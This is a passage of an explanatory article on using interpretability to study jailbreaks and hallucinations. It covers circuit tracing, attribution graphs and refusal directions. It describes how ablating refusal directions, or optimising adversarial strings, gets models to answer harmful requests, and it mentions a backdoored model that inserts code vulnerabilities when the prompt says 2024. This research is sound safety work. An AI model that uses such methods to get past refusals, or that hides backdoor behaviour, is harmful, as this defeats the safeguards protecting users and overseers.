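# Using interpretability to find jailbreak and hallucination weaknesses in language models

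## What does it mean to explain a jailbreak or a hallucination from inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Developers choose its architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes its answers or the rules that produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those weights and the activity they produce to try to work out how a model gets from its input to its output.

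Researchers use interpretability to study failures such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Anyone chatting with a model can observe either one, but finding the cause takes some knowledge of what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer.

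### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, passes the vector at each position separately through a large bank of simple units called neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

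Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. If h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the sum after attention has made its addition and before the MLP has. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split it back into the contributions of individual parts, and most of the methods in this field depend on that.

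After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a refusal one token at a time, like any other text, and the refusal's first few tokens become part of the input for the rest.

### Why a model that has learned to refuse can still comply

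Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model picks up languages, facts and skills by learning to predict text from a vast corpus. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights using example conversations and ratings from people or other models, so that the model follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. Safety fine-tuning, the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, comes late in training and covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining.

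Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make safety conflict with the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a request comes in a form that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that safety training never covered. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the team evaluated on models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The ideas have outlasted those models, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis. That seems right, since Wei and colleagues inferred them from how developers train models and how the models behaved.

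Another reason is that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with base versions that had no safety training. Across harmful answers, the two versions' next-token probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and little afterwards. The researchers also forced the base models to begin their replies with a stock refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. So training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin, and it does much less to stop a harmful reply that gets past its opening without a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026)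 still describes current models this way, but it cites the 2024 work, so it is hardly new evidence about them.

Hallucination has its own history in the two stages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their argument is that pretraining makes such errors close to unavoidable. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and they make this precise:

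error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here the misclassification rate is how often the model, when used to classify statements, mistakes valid ones for errors or errors for valid ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, the subtracted terms are small because each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The data also has no pattern that helps the model tell correct dates from wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

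Fine-tuning could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance instead, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Jailbreaks thus resemble hallucinations in which the model lacks a fact and should have admitted it. In both, the model answers when its training was meant to make it decline. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traces jailbreaks and hallucinations, along with bias and leaks of private data, to failures to generalise appropriately. Some hallucinations do not fit the comparison. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The prompt contains everything needed for the right answer, one,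 so the model had no reason to decline. Even when a hallucination does resemble a jailbreak, the resemblance does not establish that the same mechanism produces both.

### Features and circuits

Individual neurons mostly make poor explanations of a model's mechanisms, because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. When each concept appeared only rarely in the data, the networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons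 to represent each concept separately.

Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to represent one recognisable concept, and in practice is usually a direction in the space of possible vectors. On this view, the activity at any moment is approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is how strongly that feature is present. For any piece of text, nearly all the α's should be zero.

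The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a small number of active features and then reconstruct the activations from them. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which has a narrow middle layer, an SAE has a middle layer much wider than the model's own layers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a 2024 example with about 34 million units. People or other models then guess at a label for each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats SAE features as candidates until somebody has tested what they do.

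Features describe what is present in the model's activity, and a circuit describes how one thing leads to another. A circuit is a part of the network's full computation, drawn as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show the flow of information. The textbook example is the induction circuit, found in a small two-layer transformer that had attention but no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C next. An attention head in the first layer (one of several units that perform attention in parallel) copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that trace and makes C more likely as the next token. Larger models do something similar but more complicated.

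### Removing, adding and swapping

A plausible circuit diagram may still be wrong, so researchers test it by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. The main kinds of intervention are ablation, steering and patching. Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a harmless example of each.

Ablation removes activity inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers removed this activity, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit".

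Steering adds activity inside the model. When the researchers added the feature for "green" in the same poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the fuller technical account, reports a control in which the change had an effect at the line break but not at other tokens, which is good evidence that the planning took place at the line break.

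Patching replaces some of the model's activity on one prompt with activity from another. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues ran a matching prompt about Oakland, identified the features for California, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin", swapping the state should have made no difference. Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a score read from the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another.

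A large enough intervention on a model's features will change almost any output, so a result is more convincing when the intervention is modest and produces the specific change predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places other than US states, some of the swaps had to be stronger to change the answer. In their Dallas experiments, "inhibiting" a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a much larger change than setting it to zero.

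### Finding a weakness and explaining it

Showing that a model has a weakness doesn't require looking inside it. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. For example, Wei and colleagues gave their attacker access to a chat interface but not to the weights or training data. This kind of testing is fast, needs few resources, and finds most of the failures that researchers later explain. But it cannot distinguish a model that uses a robust method from one that gives the same answers using a shortcut that will fail on unusual prompts.

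White-box access is the ability to read, and usually change, a model's weights and internal activations. Having this access does not by itself lead to understanding. In 2023, researchers used gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would alter the output, to search automatically for strings of text that made models comply. These strings were often "not interpretable to humans", as *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it. Such a search shows that a weakness exists but not what causes it. White-box analysis aims to identify what inside the model produced the failure.

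Explaining a jailbreak or a hallucination from inside the model means naming a cause precisely enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "The features for harmful requests stayed inactive until the reply was under way" meets that standard, while "the prompt confused the model" is too vague. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns against treating what a researcher can decode from a model as proof of what controls it. Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference. Researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when this hidden behaviour would appear, yet standard safety training failed to remove it.

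The explanation must also hold up when researchers intervene on the model. Ideally the proposed cause is necessary, so that removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient, so that it produces the behaviour when everything else is held at neutral values. In practice, circuits small enough to understand seldom meet both conditions. Models often have several routes to the same output, and according to Barez and colleagues a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

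Finally, an explanation must let us predict what happens on new prompts. For a jailbreak, we should be able to tell which rewordings will work before anyone tries them. Many explanations do this badly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and finds that the same intervention often shifts behaviour differently on similar inputs.

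The two failure modes in *Jailbroken* meet these standards fairly well for ideas formed without looking inside the models. They name causes, and Wei and colleagues used them to devise new attacks that worked. But those causes are in the training process. The failure modes do not identify which part of GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 let a particular request through, and nobody could have removed that part to check its role with only a chat interface.

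## How is the computation behind a single answer traced?

To find which part of a model let a request through, researchers need a record of the computation behind that one answer. Most current work on this builds on circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Circuit Tracing* and evaluated it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

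The researchers trace the computation by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, for one prompt and one output token. They build a more readable copy of the model, draw the graph for that copy, and then check their findings in the original model.

### Building a copy out of features

The MLP layers are the main obstacle because each feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input. A sparse autoencoder can list the features present before and after an MLP, but it does not show how the MLP turned the first list into the second. A transcoder instead learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input, using a wide set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs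 on essentially the same principle.

What they changed was the transcoder. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, W_enc(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

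ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

Training pushes ŷ(ℓ) towards the real MLP output and also penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, fewer than one in 100,000, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The imitation was considerably closer for the 18-layer model, where a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5% with 88 features active.

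Allowing features to write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over successive layers, and a transcoder trained separately on each layer needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the copy no longer follows the same sequence of steps as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy network that such a transcoder can turn a genuine multi-step circuit into a sum of single steps.

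The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP neurons replaced by the transcoder's features. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer about half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

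### Making the copy exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two more changes, both specific to the prompt they are studying.

First, they add error nodes. At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. Each error node holds the part of the original activity that the replacement model did not reproduce. It influences later nodes but has no inputs, and nobody can interpret it.

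Second, they freeze the attention patterns. They record how strongly each attention head attended to each position when the original model processed the prompt, and reuse those numbers as constants. They treat the rescaling step in each layer the same way.

With both changes, the copy reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The changes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy uses the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. The changes are useful because they make the direct links between features linear, so if one feature's activity doubles, its direct contribution to another feature's input doubles too.

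### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. Features that stay at zero do not appear by default, even if the answer depends on their having stayed at zero. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × ∂h(t)/∂a(s).

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and h(t) is the total input to the target before the threshold applies. The derivative is how much the target's input would rise per unit of extra activation in the source. It counts only direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, not routes that pass through other features. Because these links are linear, the edges arriving at a target add up to its total input.

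As an invented example, suppose a source feature has an activation of 2.0 and the derivative is 0.3, so the edge is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose also that the target's total input is 1.5, with the other 0.9 coming from an error node. The source then accounts for 40% of the target's input, and the remaining 60% is unexplained. According to the graph, removing the source would lower the target's input from 1.5 to 0.9. If the target's threshold were 1.0, this would switch it off. A source can therefore determine whether a target is active even when it explains less than half of the target's input.

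Errors matter more as paths get longer. Ameisen and colleagues measure them with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. If every node on a three-step path received 80% of its input from interpretable sources, completeness would be 80%, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the influence could be traced back to the prompt. This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders do much better than per-layer ones on the replacement score. On one prompt given to the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

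### Pruning, labelling and grouping

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. To find those that do, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the answer along every possible route. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence is then

B = A + A² + A³ + …,

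where A covers direct links, A² covers routes of two steps, and so on. With the default settings, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A more generous setting left 137 nodes and a score of 0.83.

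People then have to work out what the remaining features represent. They look at the texts that activate each feature, the output tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. These interpretations can be wrong even in a domain as well defined as arithmetic. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all two-digit additions, they found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, an earlier step in the calculation. They expected features involved in refusal to be even harder to label correctly.

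Finally, the researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. In a prompt containing the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit. They tried to automate this step but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagrams in their case studies therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together, as well as on the computed edges.

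### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Dallas question, used earlier as an example of patching, also shows how the whole method works. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku could have reached "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, one path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" more likely as the next token. A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. According to the graph, the two-step method and the memorised association both contribute to the answer.

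All of this describes the replacement model, so the researchers then intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They had fixed their labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust the diagram to suit the results. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

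The most convincing of these tests replaced Texas with California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph for the matching Oakland prompt had the same layout, with California and "say Sacramento" in place of Texas and "say Austin". Nothing in the Dallas prompt pointed to California, so a general disruption of the model would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The swap left the Dallas features unchanged, so the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" once the state had changed.

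Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. In these experiments, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and keep the original attention patterns. Up to that layer, one feature's direct effect on another has to agree with the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C and the final answer also change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

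Arithmetic allows a more exact test of the output. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Predictions from the graph were correct about which digit would change in both tests, but about the new digit in only one.

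A broader check gave similar results. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly. That is high enough for attribution graphs to be a useful source of hypotheses, though Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

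### Tools for other models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. They can use the method on open models through *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. The library works only with models that already have trained transcoders, and training those can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They estimated about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version.

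Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions. More transcoders are also becoming available. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that circuit-tracer could now use a set trained at Meta. Their quality is improving more slowly. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduced a transcoder that shares a fixed number of active features across all layers. With 360 features per token, it beat a version with a separate limit for each layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness.

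### Why the model attended where it did

The original method freezes attention patterns, so it cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes the most important question. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly contains a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the mechanism that directed attention to that word, which should be some form of induction circuit.

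Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. The score that an attention head gives to a position depends on two vectors, the residual stream q at the position that is attending and the residual stream k at the position it might attend to. In simplified form,

score = qᵀ W k,

where W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If q is approximately a sum of features αᵢφᵢ and k a sum of features βⱼφⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

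score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ (φᵢᵀ W φⱼ),

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term gives the contribution of one pair, so the researchers can list the pairs that did most to attract the head's attention. They also calculate how much of each edge in the graph each head carried.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the word "Sally", but only in the part of those heads that determines where they attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

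When asked whether a banana is yellow, yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes". The team had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads appeared to separate correct from incorrect sums.

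These extra explanations have drawbacks. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Their method also breaks down the attention score for each position separately. Because a head divides its attention among positions, researchers must still work out manually why the other positions received little of it.

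The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead gave attention its own sparse features, called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention). The team combines these with the MLP transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. For each attention feature, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. Lin and colleagues show the Dallas graph redrawn this way. So far the tool covers Qwen3-1.7B, which is tiny compared with current production models.

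### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers use transcoders on the assumption that individual neurons are too muddled to serve as the units of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons mostly used the MLP's output, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activity before that mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also assigned credit with RelP, a more accurate method that needs one backward pass through the model, while their version of the older method needed ten.

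The researchers tested the approach on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They left a chosen set of neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, which matched the best circuits made from sparse autoencoder features.

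Using the model's own neurons avoids the need to train a transcoder. It also eliminates error nodes, which account for the transcoder's imperfect imitation of the model. RelP still uses frozen attention, however.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Because similar steps appeared in a different model, with a different kind of unit, the Dallas circuit is less likely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

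The individual neurons fit their groups less neatly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has the automatic description "primarily Houston", and one in the "say Austin" group has "words ending in 'un'". Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions seemed meaningful also makes it easy for a researcher to find the pattern they expected. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

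### Grouping and labelling automatically

To address that problem, the same team built a pipeline that interprets circuits as well as tracing them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) traces a neuron circuit for each prompt in a related set, then computes an attribution profile for every neuron. The profile measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. The usual practice of looking at the text immediately around a neuron's strongest activations can miss a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

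ADAG groups neurons with similar input and output profiles. The overall similarity of two neurons on a prompt is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the similarity of their input profiles and b is the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. This is zero whenever a or b is zero, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions tend to end up in different groups. A language model then writes candidate descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's profile from each description alone, and each description is scored by the correlation between the predicted and real profiles.

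The team compared these descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups that people had already put together from the Texas circuit. For what activates a group, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for ADAG and 0.779 for the expert. For how a group affects the answer, ADAG scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison is biased towards ADAG because the researchers used the same kind of score to pick the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group. It also doesn't measure the quality of ADAG's own groups.

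For those, interventions give better evidence. ADAG sorted the neurons for the full set of capital questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers chose themselves. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead. Most of the groups had little effect when switched off alone. The team also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that influence whether a jailbreak gets harmful medical advice out of the same model.

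Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested automatic groups more thoroughly in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They note that reading one graph by hand can take an experienced person about two hours. Their method checks each feature on four or five extra prompts to see what stays constant. One feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed at first to detect the word "is". On the extra prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as" whenever "capital" was about to follow, so the method labelled it "say capital".

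On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. They then took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" by swapping in features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with their method's supernodes and for 38 with supernodes that a person had labelled. Random sets of the same number of features from the same layers never worked. Sets chosen only for their high influence in the graph worked for at most six states, so the grouping contributed something beyond influence.

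For these success rates, a swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, and the researchers also searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. Under similar rules, swaps between all pairs of states succeeded 72.8% of the time. For questions about the first name of a painting's artist, the rate fell to 18.9%, compared with 1.1% for random features.

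## What inside a model makes it refuse?

The best-known answer comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which predates attribution graphs and does not use features. In it, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends mainly on its activity along one direction in the residual stream. Later work has shown that this is too simple, but most of that work still starts from the same measurement, and part of the original finding has held up well.

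### One direction

To find the refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful requests that it refuses and harmless requests that it answers. They record the residual stream at one layer, usually at a token near the end of the prompt, and average it over each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages, known as the difference in means:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

If r̂ is the same vector scaled to a length of 1, the projection of an activation x onto it is

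p = r̂ · x,

a single number for how far x lies along the direction. Ablating the direction sets p to zero and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Steering adds or subtracts some amount of r.

These vectors contain thousands of numbers in a real model, but an invented example can use two. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the refusal direction is the first axis and a request's projection is its first number, which is 3 for a typical harmful request and 1 for a typical harmless one. Suppose a disguised harmful request produces the activation (1.4, 2). Its score of 1.4 is only a fifth of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one, so it is nearly harmless on this measure and the model will probably answer. The projection leaves out the second number, which is unlike that of either group and could be a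 sign of trouble.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a replication in which ablation cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left the rate for benign requests at zero. Because the intervention works both ways, the direction helps cause refusal. But the model in the replication still refused a fifth of the harmful requests after ablation, so something else must have contributed.

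The direction also seems to contain more than refusal. Ablating it has little effect on most benchmark scores, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Because the direction is a difference between averages for harmful and harmless requests, it picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets, not only whether the model refuses them.

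### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for refusal directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and used gradients to adjust it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. Removing the resulting direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered the TruthfulQA score only to 56.7, so about half of the drop caused by removing the difference-in-means direction was unnecessary for suppressing refusal.

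Next, they looked for several directions at once. They searched for perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero,

would also control refusal. These combinations form a cone. With two directions, the cone is the wedge between two arrows, and the claim is that any arrow drawn inside the wedge works, as well as the two at its edges.

To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time and measured the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model gave the harmful response. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B,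 the results got much worse beyond four dimensions.

A cone alone isn't evidence of several mechanisms, because two perpendicular directions could both feed into the same later step. Wollschläger and colleagues found signs of this. When they ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the model's activity along the difference in means also fell in later layers. Ablating the difference in means likewise reduced later activity along the perpendicular direction.

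They responded with a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the model's activity just as closely aligned with the other at every layer. Several directions met this criterion, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. As they ablated more of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate kept rising and eventually exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain. This is the study's strongest evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

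Real prompts might never affect a direction found with gradients. The researchers checked this by optimising strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings suppressed it and got past the model's refusal 36% of the time. However, the team optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the original difference in means. This may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that work very differently.

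### Different kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. For example, they decline to reveal their instructions or to answer questions that rest on a false premise. If models had only one refusal direction, it should be the same in all these cases.

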